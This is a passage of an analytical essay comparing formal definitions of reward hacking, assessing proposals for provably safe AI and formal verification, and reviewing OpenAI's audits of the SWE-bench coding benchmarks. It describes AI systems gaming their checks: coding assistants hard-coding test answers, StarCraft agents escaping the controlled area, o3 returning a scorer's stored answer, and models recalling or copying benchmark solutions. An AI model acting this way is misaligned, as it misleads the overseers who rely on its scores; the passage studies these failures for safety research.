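With that condition added, the main definitions are more alike than they appear in the table. Each requires two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, but they differ in which pairs count. Skalse and colleagues allow any two available policies. The baseline definition compares the trained policy with the base policy, and over-optimisation compares two stages of one training run. Hacking under either of these two narrower definitions therefore implies a hackable pair, but a hackable pair can exist without either kind of hacking. In the partial gain, the pair ranked in opposite orders is the loophole and an honest policy that the agent may never have tried, so comparing only the start and end of training misses it.

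The choice of baseline is also open. Marklund and colleagues object that the base policy is a free parameter, and that an agent may do worse than a good base policy without causing harm. To define catastrophe, they use the value that people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The choice of baseline can change the verdict in either direction. Suppose that in the partial-gain case, the base policy's return of 10 came from old software, and that people doing the work by hand would have achieved 13. The agent then improved on the base policy but left people worse off than they would have been without it.

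Marklund and colleagues point out that a single baseline also doesn't show how bad a policy is, because it treats one that falls just short the same as one that does enormous damage. They add a second reference point, orthogonal value, which is what people would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. In the building game Minecraft, for instance, this could mean blocks scattered at random where players had built a city. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far performance has fallen from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. If the baseline were 13 and the orthogonal value −87, a return of 12 would be 1 percent of the way down. Nobody seems to have built this scale into a definition of reward hacking, though it would be easy to do.

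The definitions also differ on how much optimisation they require. Skalse and colleagues count any search that tends to move towards a higher proxy return, whether or not it gets near the maximum. Such a search need not involve training. Suppose 5 percent of the coding assistant's programs hard-code the answers, 1 percent are correct and the rest fail the tests. The assistant writes 20 programs for each task, runs the tests and submits one that passes, if any do. The share of hard-coded submissions rises from 5 to about 59 percent, although the model has not changed. Gao and colleagues counted this kind of selection as optimisation in their study of reward models, and by that standard the assistant has optimised for the test score. Even so, the baseline definition would not count the result as hacking, because the share of correct submissions also rises, from 1 to about 12 percent.

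A definition also has to specify whose intention counts, and when. Misspecified-reward exploitation depends on what the developers wanted, and task gaming on what the user wanted. These can conflict, and one person can want different things for different purposes. In one prompt, Hu and colleagues told the model that the training run was meant to test the environments for weaknesses, and that reward hacking was "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". A program that ends the tests early doesn't solve the programming problem, but it reveals a weakness in the environment. The time at which intentions are judged matters for the sliding humanoid, and also when a system changes what people want. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach, and so serves them well if judged by their new preferences.

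The last question is whether the high score must explain the failure. Suppose two robots train on the proxy [1, 0, 0], which counts only the attic, and both end up cleaning only the attic. The first stopped cleaning the other rooms because they earned it nothing. The second has a bug in its training code that kept it from learning to use the stairs. Both have a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while a base policy that cleans each room half the time has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. Both robots are hacking by the baseline definition, even with the extra condition. Only the first fits the ordinary idea of reward hacking, but no definition that depends only on behaviour and reward functions could separate them.

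*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* includes a cause in its definition, requiring a policy to maximise the proxy "by exploiting loopholes, leading to poor performance" on the true reward. It cites Skalse and colleagues for the formalism, but their formula contains nothing about loopholes or causes. One could test for the cause by retraining both robots on the true reward and changing nothing else. The first would clean the whole house, while the second would stay in the attic. This experiment needs a true reward to train on, so it is feasible mainly in simulators.

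### Results and explanations

The two robots suggest a reason why reward hacking might be harder to define than alignment. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A definition of alignment is a condition on results. Given a true reward and a tolerance, we need to know only how well the system does.
2. To call a failure reward hacking is also to explain it. The system did badly because it pursued a flawed measure.
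3. Two systems can produce the same results for different reasons.
4. A condition on results therefore cannot define reward hacking, and a definition has to include something about causes.
5. Researchers have a standard way to measure results, which is expected return, but no standard way to decide what caused a failure.

If all this is right, we should expect definitions of alignment to take a settled form and definitions of reward hacking to multiply.

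When a behaviour has more than one cause, its classification can depend on which cause the researchers choose to repair. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents were trained to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. The agents had actually learned to run out of the area in which the simulator gave them control, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them. Dharna and colleagues classify this as exploiting a weakness in the environment, because the researchers fixed it by changing how the boundary worked. They add that they would have classified the same behaviour as hacking the reward function if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving.

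The first step is much weaker, because alignment has no settled definition either. The five formal relations described earlier differ even on whether a policy that fails unacceptably in 1 percent of its runs is aligned. Not all of them are conditions on what a system achieves. Nayebi's criterion, for instance, concerns what the members of a group believe.

The argument also compares unlike things, the formal definitions of alignment and the everyday idea of reward hacking. The leading formal definitions of reward hacking leave out causes almost entirely. Skalse and colleagues compare returns, and Laidlaw and colleagues add little more than that the policy resulted from optimising the proxy. The everyday idea of alignment, however, involves causes. Many people would hesitate to call a system aligned if it behaved well only because someone was watching, even if someone always was. Such a system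 could satisfy the verifier of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which checks only what happens. Most of the contrast disappears if we compare the formal definitions with each other, or the everyday ideas with each other.

Both notions also depend on a true reward that nobody has defined. "Within ε of the best return" and "worse than the base policy" are precise only if a true reward function R is assumed. Skalse and colleagues treat unhackability as an alternative to ε-value alignment and note that neither implies the other. In the cleaning example, a robot that cleans nothing falls short of the best return by the full 3 points even if its proxy is the unhackable [2, 2, 2]. A robot that cleans the whole house is exactly aligned even if it trained on the hackable [1, 0, 0]. But if unhackability can serve as a standard of alignment, it is hard to maintain that only one of the two notions has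 an exact definition.

Another objection is that reward hacking already has a standard definition, the one from 2022, and some authors do treat it as standard. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* restates it under the heading "Reward Hacking" and bases its own notion of model exploitation on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives it as the formal definition.

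Yet authors who cite the definition often adjust it. The overview adds that most practical reward functions are hackable "to some degree", although the original is a yes-or-no relation. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* adds the idea of loopholes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the definition canonical but apply it to just two policies. Marklund and colleagues object that knowing that a pair of reward functions is hackable is not enough to tell whether the resulting policy helps or harms anyone. The definition is closest to standard as an account of hackability, a property of two reward functions. Researchers agree much less on how to define the event, which is what people usually mean when they say that a system hacked its reward.

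The argument explains part of the difference. It accounts for the difficulty with botched training and with the robot that never learned to use the stairs, where the results look like hacking but the causes do not. It does not explain the disagreement over the partial gain, which depends on which policies are compared. Whose intention counts and how good is good enough are questions as open for alignment as for reward hacking. Reward hacking has one additional, seemingly serious source of disagreement, but the difference is one of degree.

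### Several definitions for several purposes

Perhaps no single definition is needed, because different definitions suit different decisions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, notes that "reward hacking" covers distinct mechanisms: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and neglecting unmeasured qualities. It advises against pooling them into one rate. A developer choosing between reward functions before training might ask whether any conflict in ranking is possible, and how large it could be. Someone deciding whether to replace an existing system needs a comparison with a baseline, while someone deciding when to stop training needs to know how true reward changes as training proceeds. A customer who finds hard-coded answers in a program has a faulty product regardless of what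 the training rewarded.

Formal work on fairness shows that a field can keep several exact definitions of one word. Suppose a tool flags defendants who are likely to reoffend, and we test it on two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
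| Share of reoffenders flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

One definition of fairness requires a flag to mean the same thing in both groups. The tool satisfies it, because 80 percent of flagged people reoffend in each. Another requires people who will not reoffend to run the same risk of a false alarm. The tool violates this one badly, since they are four times as likely to be flagged in group A. The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who do, and t the share of reoffenders flagged, then the false alarm rate is

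p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If p differs between the groups but v and t are the same in both, the false alarm rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false alarms or catches nobody. A judge who relies on the flag has reason to care about v, and an innocent defendant has reason to care about false alarms. Both understand the word "fair", and more research into its meaning would not remove the conflict.

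The comparison with fairness supports keeping several definitions of reward hacking, although satisfying one definition in the fairness example rules out satisfying the other, and the definitions of reward hacking can all be satisfied at once. A robot that trains on the true reward and learns to clean the whole house does not count as reward hacking under any of them, and a cautious developer could require a policy both to beat its baseline and to show no drop from its peak. The definitions of reward hacking also apply to different things, namely reward functions, trained policies or single answers, whereas the fairness definitions all describe the same tool applied to the same people. Two researchers who don't say which kind of hacking they mean can therefore seem to contradict each other without noticing that they are discussing different things. For example, a proxy can be hackable in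 the sense of Skalse and colleagues even though a policy trained on it, with a suitable penalty, provably does no worse than the base policy.

Having several definitions also lets whoever reports on a system choose one that it passes. *EvalSafetyGap* cites exploit rates of 0.6 percent for the model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning. Both figures come from one benchmark of tool use, so it is reasonable to compare them with each other, but not with a rate from a benchmark that counts something else. A developer who reported only misspecified-reward exploitation could truthfully give the coding assistant a rate of zero, even if customers kept finding hard-coded answers in their programs.

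## Proving that a system meets a specification

An exploit rate describes only the runs someone has examined, but a proof can also cover the rest, even if there are infinitely many. Programmers can already prove that a sorting program puts every possible list in order, and some researchers want similar proofs for AI systems. Such a proof would show that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification is the right one.

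### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that world model. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more effects than will actually occur.

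Suppose a cleaning robot's motor burns out above 100 degrees, and the specification is that the motor never gets hotter than that. In the world model, the motor starts at 20 degrees, hard cleaning heats it by at most 10 degrees per step, and gentle cleaning never heats it. The robot cleans hard only when the motor is at 90 degrees or below. If the motor is within the limit before a step, it is within the limit afterwards, because the robot either cleans gently or starts from at most 90. The motor therefore never burns out, however long the robot runs.

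The proof uses only one fact about the robot, that it never cleans hard above 90 degrees. A neural network that nobody understands could make all the other decisions, as long as a small program blocked hard cleaning above that temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise let developers produce the AI system in any way, provided that the verifier can check the system or its outputs. Without a world model, however, one could prove only that the robot gives certain outputs for certain thermometer readings. Proving that those outputs keep the motor from burning out requires a model of the motor.

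Each part can be stronger or weaker. World models range from black-box simulators to models that experts have fully audited or derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues accept either certainty or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure as a guarantee.

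### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger proposal that powerful AI should consist of proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only this code. AI systems could write the code and the proofs, while people kept control of the specifications and the proof checker. The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker for Metamath, a formal language that can express ordinary mathematics, takes only about 300 lines of Python, so people could accept a proof from an AI system they did not trust.

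Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of these deployed systems would not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms during training, and AI tools would then rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code. This is the most speculative step, and nobody appears to have done it for a whole large language model.

They also argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI system may find. This is correct in principle for a fully described computer, since one could check every state. But a system can be safe even if nobody is able to write down the proof. A device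 with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof can also leave out part of the real machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

Neither programme seems to have produced a general-purpose AI system with such a guarantee by 2026. Their supporters cite narrower or older successes, such as aircraft controllers and seL4, the core of an operating system, which took enormous effort to verify. Within a year of the 2024 paper, one defender conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but pointed to projects funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked.

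### A network with 129 parameters

Proofs about trained neural networks exist on a small scale. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, trained a network with two inputs, 32 hidden units and one output, for a total of 129 adjustable parameters. The network was meant to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

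The verifier used interval bound propagation, which takes a range for each input and calculates a range for every hidden unit, then a lower bound on the output. If that bound is at least 0.5, the property holds at every point in the box defined by the input ranges. Agarwal certified a box covering 49 percent of the region. For a box covering 64 percent, the bound fell below 0.5, so the result was inconclusive. For the whole region, the bound was 0.0002.

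Such bounds can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the output is 1 + a − b, where the hidden units a and b both equal an input between 0 and 1. The output is always 1, but the method treats a and b as independent, so it includes the impossible case a = 0, b = 1 and gives a lower bound of 0. If we split the input range at 0.5 and check each half separately, the lower bound is 0.5 in both halves, so the two certificates together prove a lower bound of 0.5 for the whole range.

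Agarwal tried a series of boxes, each containing the last, but did not report splitting the region up, so 49 percent is not the most that anyone could certify. A computer could even check this network exactly. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a line in the plane of inputs, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear within each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and checking every corner would be almost instant. The property might be false somewhere, because the network classified only 95 percent of a grid of test points correctly.

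### Large networks and arbitrary programs

Exact checks like this become impractical for large networks. A network with n ReLU units has up to 2^n patterns of units switched on and off, and the number that actually occur can grow very quickly with the number of inputs and layers. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, according to Agarwal, that deciding whether some input violates the specification is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed violation, but unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can quickly settle the question for every network. A particular network may still be easy to verify.

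The problem is undecidable for programs in general. By Rice's theorem (1953), if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

To see why, suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program is aligned, and that a program that never responds doesn't count as aligned. Given any program P and an aligned program M, we can write a new program that runs P to the end, ignores the result and then behaves exactly like M. If P eventually stops, the new program is aligned. If P runs forever, the new program never responds, so it isn't aligned. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program. If a program that never responds does count as aligned, the same argument works with a misaligned M.

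The theorem rules out any procedure that works for all programs, but it does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the one about the robot's motor. Developers can use only programs they can prove safe and reject the rest, even if some of those are safe.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) defend this approach in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that the alignment of an arbitrary model is undecidable, which their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, derives from Rice's theorem. But they argue that developers can build an unlimited number of aligned systems by combining operations already proved to be aligned.

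This works only if the property still holds when operations are combined. If every operation keeps the motor at or below 100 degrees, so does any sequence of them. But proving that each operation is safe on its own doesn't always prove that a sequence of them is safe. For example, a robot can safely clean a bath with bleach or with an acidic cleaner, but using one straight after the other can release chlorine gas.

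Undecidability also has little bearing on most deployed language models. Agarwal points out that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a model with finite numerical precision and a fixed context window, the maximum length of text it can process. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs, which could in principle all be checked. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of just 1,000, there are 10^5,000 full-length inputs, too many to check in practice.

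### What nine queries leave undecided

Agarwal also claims that verification faces a statistical barrier, because a verifier can test only finitely many inputs. The example is a family of simple systems, each with a threshold θ between 0 and 1. A system outputs 1 if its input x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05.

Suppose a tester checks the outputs at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If all nine are 1, then θ is below 0.1, but it could be on either side of 0.05. A verifier that never certifies a misaligned system must reject every system that produces these outputs. It therefore wrongly rejects the aligned ones among them, which make up 5 percent of the range of θ. In general, n queries leave a gap of at least 1/(n + 1) between 0 and 1. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, the verifier wrongly rejects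 at least 1/(2(n + 1)) of the range.

This bound depends on placing the boundary after the tester has chosen the queries. A tester who knows that the boundary is 0.05 can query the system at 0.05. An output of 1 shows that θ is less than 0.05, and an output of 0 shows that it is at least 0.05. That one query classifies every system correctly except the one with θ = 0.05.

The argument also assumes that the verifier learns about a system only from its outputs. Anyone who can read the program can find θ directly. Agarwal states the theorem for any verifier that runs in a reasonable time, but interval bound propagation is an exception because a single calculation can certify infinitely many inputs. Similarly, a finite proof shows that a sorting algorithm, Agarwal's own opening example, works on every list. The theorem holds for testing from outside, which is all that most users of a commercial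 chatbot can do, but it does not limit proofs that use the program or the network's weights.

Agarwal combines the two barriers into a trilemma. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. No verifier can be all three for every system, but any two are possible together.

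| What the verifier keeps | What it gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | Tractability | Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou |
| Soundness and tractability | Completeness | Interval bound propagation |
| Completeness and tractability | Soundness | Answering "aligned" every time |

For ReLU networks, the trilemma follows from NP-completeness alone, assuming P ≠ NP, so the problems with the statistical argument don't affect it. Agarwal also places RLHF scores in the last row, but a threshold on a reward model's score can both reject aligned systems and pass misaligned ones, so it may be neither sound nor complete.

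Completeness is often the easiest of the three to give up. A car manufacturer only needs a method that can certify the car it builds, not every safe car. It can also limit the certificate to a range of conditions, though Agarwal warns that ensuring this range covers real use can be harder than the verification itself. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors that detect when conditions leave the range and switch to a simpler backup system with a smaller set of safety rules.

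### A claim that safe systems have zero volume

Yao (2025) is much more pessimistic, concluding in *The Alignment Trap* that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". Yao gives five kinds of mathematical argument for this, but several nearly assume the conclusion.

One theorem states that, among all possible settings of a network's parameters, the safe ones have measure zero, so a randomly chosen network would have zero probability of being safe. Yao assumes that a small change in the parameters generally alters the network's margin of safety, and infers that some small change will always make a safe network unsafe. This doesn't follow if the margin is larger than the change. In the threshold example, a system with θ = 0.02 stays aligned unless θ rises by more than 0.03, and aligned systems fill 5 percent of the range. In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies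 (0.372 percent) met the safety threshold. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but if the safe policies had measure zero, the simulation should have found none.

Another theorem is based on counting possible behaviours. If a system receives 4 bits of input, there are 16 possible inputs and 65,536 ways to answer each of them yes or no. Yao assumes that only one of these 65,536 behaviours is safe. If safety instead required only that the system answer no to one dangerous input, half of the behaviours would be safe. Neither fraction can be used to predict what training would produce, because training does not choose behaviours at random.

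Yao's argument about verification is stronger. Yao proves that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for questions about whether a property holds for every input. To the objection that this is only a worst case, Yao replies that a capable system will search for the rare conditions in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand safety on every input, but the theorem concerns the hardest systems a verifier might have to check, and developers can choose which systems to submit.

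Yao's argument about the limits of testing is stronger. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a second and one in a billion goes wrong, it fails about every 12 days. Showing by testing alone that the failure rate is below one in a billion, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 3 billion independent trials without a failure. This difficulty is a reason to look for proofs, and it doesn't show that none can exist.

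### When the world model is wrong

The proof about the robot assumes that hard cleaning heats the motor by at most 10 degrees. If hard cleaning heats the motor by 12 degrees in hot weather, a robot that starts at 90 degrees reaches 102 and burns out its motor. The proof contains no mistake, but it is about a model whose limit on motor heating was too low.

Andrew Dickson makes this his main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal verification tool to check that the onboard programs would run without internal errors, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites estimates that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from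 50 to about 40 percent.

He considers the threats that matter most to AI safety much harder to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a minimal cell of 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring a body precisely enough to start the simulation would also be difficult. A map of one millionth of a human brain, completed in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly described the biological knowledge required as "wildly past the state of the art".

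Proof does not always require simulation. A pendulum without friction keeps the same total energy, and this alone limits how high it can swing. A commenter on Dickson's post also objected that he had attacked a broader claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine that rejects every sequence on a list can meet this specification without a model of the human body. But it might not stop a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed, and no simple law like the conservation of energy distinguishes harmful from harmless DNA.

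Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that guaranteed safe AI does not depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues show how uncertainty about the model would enter the calculation. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

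(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 1/10,000, this is 90 percent for 1,000 steps but 37 percent for 10,000. The formula is correct, but someone still has to find ε empirically, because the verifier cannot determine it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can become capable of reliably carrying out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. A model that is accurate enough for an AI system to use may also be impossible for people to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Critics can then challenge the figure of 10 degrees and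 measure it. But the resulting guarantee is conditional on those assumptions, and "provably safe" suggests a stronger one.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them, without predicting which will occur. This can work for a car. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from the car's path and can move at no more than 3 metres per second, so they need at least two thirds of a second to reach it. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop in that time if it is going no faster than about 19 kilometres per hour. The proof holds whatever the pedestrian decides to do, but the car has to travel more slowly.

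It is much less clear how this would work for a chatbot. If the model includes every possible reaction to advice, it includes harmful reactions to almost any advice, and only a silent chatbot would pass. Excluding some reactions requires a theory of how people respond to what they read. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme, asked how anyone could produce a set of possible human responses that is both complete and useful. The defenders do not seem to have a worked example that answers this.

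A sound proof is useful only if it describes the machine actually in use. Dickson notes that the buyer of a DNA synthesiser cannot easily tell whether its circuits match the ones in the proof, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot check at all. He concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, but they list provable models of tamper detection among the problems still to solve.

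These objections are weakest when a program interacts mostly with other programs. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought most of the proposals were too immature to help soon, but that the work on software security was worth saving. A proof that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials requires a model of the computer and of what an attacker can do to it, but not a model of the human body.

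## When the specification is itself a proxy

Suppose developers prove that a login program admits nobody without a valid password. The program will still admit a thief who has stolen one, and the proof will still be correct. The developers wanted to admit only the account's owner, but their specification used a valid password as a proxy for being the owner.

A specification permits a set of behaviours, and a proof shows that the system stays within that set, which may still include behaviours people would reject. A cleaning robot whose motor provably never gets hotter than 100 degrees may clean nothing. Its developers could add a requirement that every room be clean by evening, and define "clean" as a low reading on the dirt sensor. A robot that covers its sensor would meet both requirements, and a verifier would correctly certify it.

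Even a small gap in a specification matters if the search for a design favours designs that exploit it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the designs that meet a specification is unacceptable. A developer who picks one verified design at random has a 0.1 percent chance of getting a bad one. If the developer generates 1,000 verified designs and keeps the cheapest, the chance could be as high as 63 percent, because bad designs can save money by skipping work that nobody thought to require. Gao and colleagues studied this kind of best-of-n selection, but here every candidate has been proved to meet the specification.

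Laidlaw and colleagues similarly object that constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises its reward within fixed limits, only moves the difficulty from designing a reward function to choosing the constraints and their weights. This objection is fair if the constraints have to cover everything people care about, but less so for a single limit, such as one on a motor's temperature.

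### The inputs each certificate needs

One could take a definition of reward hacking and prove that a system does not meet it, instead of writing a specification from scratch. Proofs based on different definitions would establish different things, and each would need an input that the verifier cannot supply.

| What the proof would certify | Input it needs | Can developers get it? |
|---|---|---|
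| Proxy and true reward never conflict | The true reward's ranking of policies, or tight limits on the true reward | Mostly in simulators |
| The policy does no worse than the base policy | A lower limit on the correlation between proxy and true reward | Partly, if people can score samples |
| Training stops before the true return falls | An upper limit on the angle between the two rewards | Rarely |
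| The agent does not tamper with its reward | A model of the reward channel | For some software |
| The agent neglects nothing important | A list of everything important | For narrow tasks |
| The model does not cheat on its task | An exact statement of the task | Sometimes, in mathematics and programming |

The definition in the first row is the most demanding. If a system can choose at random, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so proving that a proxy is unhackable requires knowing the true ranking. Developers can still use a proof to compare two reward functions they have written down, because that doesn't require knowing what anyone wants. For example, adding potential-based rewards changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the old and new functions are an unhackable pair whatever the old one was. But if the old function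 rewarded a boat for hitting targets when people wanted it to finish the race, the new one has the same fault.

Comparing two particular policies takes less information. Suppose the designer of the three-room robot knows only that each room is worth between 1 and 1.5. The base policy cleans each room half the time, and the trained policy always cleans the attic and the bedroom but never the kitchen. In the worst case for the trained policy, the kitchen is worth 1.5 and the other rooms 1 each. Compared with the base policy, it then gains 1 and loses 0.75, so it is better under every true reward the designer considers possible. If a room could be worth anything from 0.5 to 2, the worst case would be a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 1, and the proof would fail.

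Another kind of limit is an upper bound on the proxy's error in every state. Laidlaw and colleagues think such bounds do not apply to many realistic cases, because a proxy can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states.

Their own chi-squared bound needs only the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. People can estimate it by scoring a sample, but the sample can miss a rare disaster such as outcome c in the earlier example (proxy reward 5, true reward −10). If 1,000 sampled choices contain no c, its probability could still be as high as 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and the correlation could be as low as 0.26. The recommended penalty would then be 97 percent as strong as for a proxy with no correlation.

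This calculation assumes that no unseen outcome is worse than c. If an unseen outcome could be arbitrarily bad, no finite sample would establish that the correlation is positive. The people who score the sample can also be wrong. The judges who watched the robot hand would have reported successful grasps. If a proxy shares their mistake, the estimated correlation will be too high, and the certificate will guarantee performance only by the judges' standard.

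Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rely on comparisons between runs instead of scores. Besides their guarantee for two policies, they prove a bound on cumulative regret, the total true return lost during learning by not using the best policy. The proof applies to a version of their method that explores more systematically. It assumes finitely many states and actions, comparisons that follow the same probability formula as in RLHF, and a true return that is a weighted sum of known features of each run. The last assumption holds only if someone has listed every feature that matters. If the list omits maintenance, for instance, the bound no longer applies to what people want.

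A guarantee against tampering needs a model of the reward channel, meaning everything between the agent's behaviour and the number it receives. This can be feasible for software. If an agent has no permission to write to the file containing the scoring program, a model of the operating system can be used to prove that the file will stay unchanged. But write protection would not have stopped o3 from returning the answer that METR's scoring program had already stored. A useful model would also have to include the computer's memory and clock, and any people who assign the scores.

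### Two audits of programming tests

OpenAI's audits of two widely used programming benchmarks show that their checks often fail to match their purpose. Programming should be one of the easier areas to write accurate checks for, because people can run the code and inspect the result.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model has to fix a reported fault without seeing the tests that will judge its solution. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers then reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138:

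- in 35.5 percent, the tests required details of implementation that the problem did not mention;
- in 18.8 percent, the tests checked for functions that the problem did not ask for;
- the remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another, the original developers had fixed three faults at once. The problem described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

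The percentage applies only to the 138 audited problems. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the full benchmark, and the other 362 may contain more. But those may not be faulty at the same rate, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a good model often failed. This selection favours finding tests that reject correct solutions. A test that accepts bad code makes a problem look solved, so OpenAI probably would not have selected that problem for the audit.

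The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both kinds of error in SWE-bench Pro. This benchmark was meant to be a harder and more realistic replacement, and OpenAI had recommended it. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five software engineers also separately reviewed each flagged task.

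| Result | Tasks | Share of all 731 | Share of the 286 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken according to the agent-assisted review | 200 | 27.4% | 70% |
| Broken according to the engineers | 249 | 34.1% | 87% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, classed between 15 and 24 percent of the tasks as unsolvable because the request was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names that the original programmers had used. This range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it does not include tasks whose tests were too lenient.

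Lenient tests matter most for reward hacking, because they don't fully check what the task asked for and so let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, more than twice the 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review, even though both sets of reviewers had the reference solution.

Models also passed tasks that they arguably should have failed. In eight months, the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent, or about 587 tasks. The agent-assisted review classed only 531 tasks as unbroken, so a model with that pass rate must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Only about 30 tasks had a lenient test as their main fault, so the model must also have passed some with other faults. In those, it might have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training.

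OpenAI found signs of such memory in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the audit had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem did not explicitly request, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from a later release of the software. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

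A formal specification would help with some of these faults because a proof covers every input, so an incomplete fix is less likely to pass. But a specification that required a function called `get_annotation` would reject the same correct solutions as the tests did. A proof also would not correct a mismatch between the request and the check, as happened when the tests covered three faults and the problem described one.

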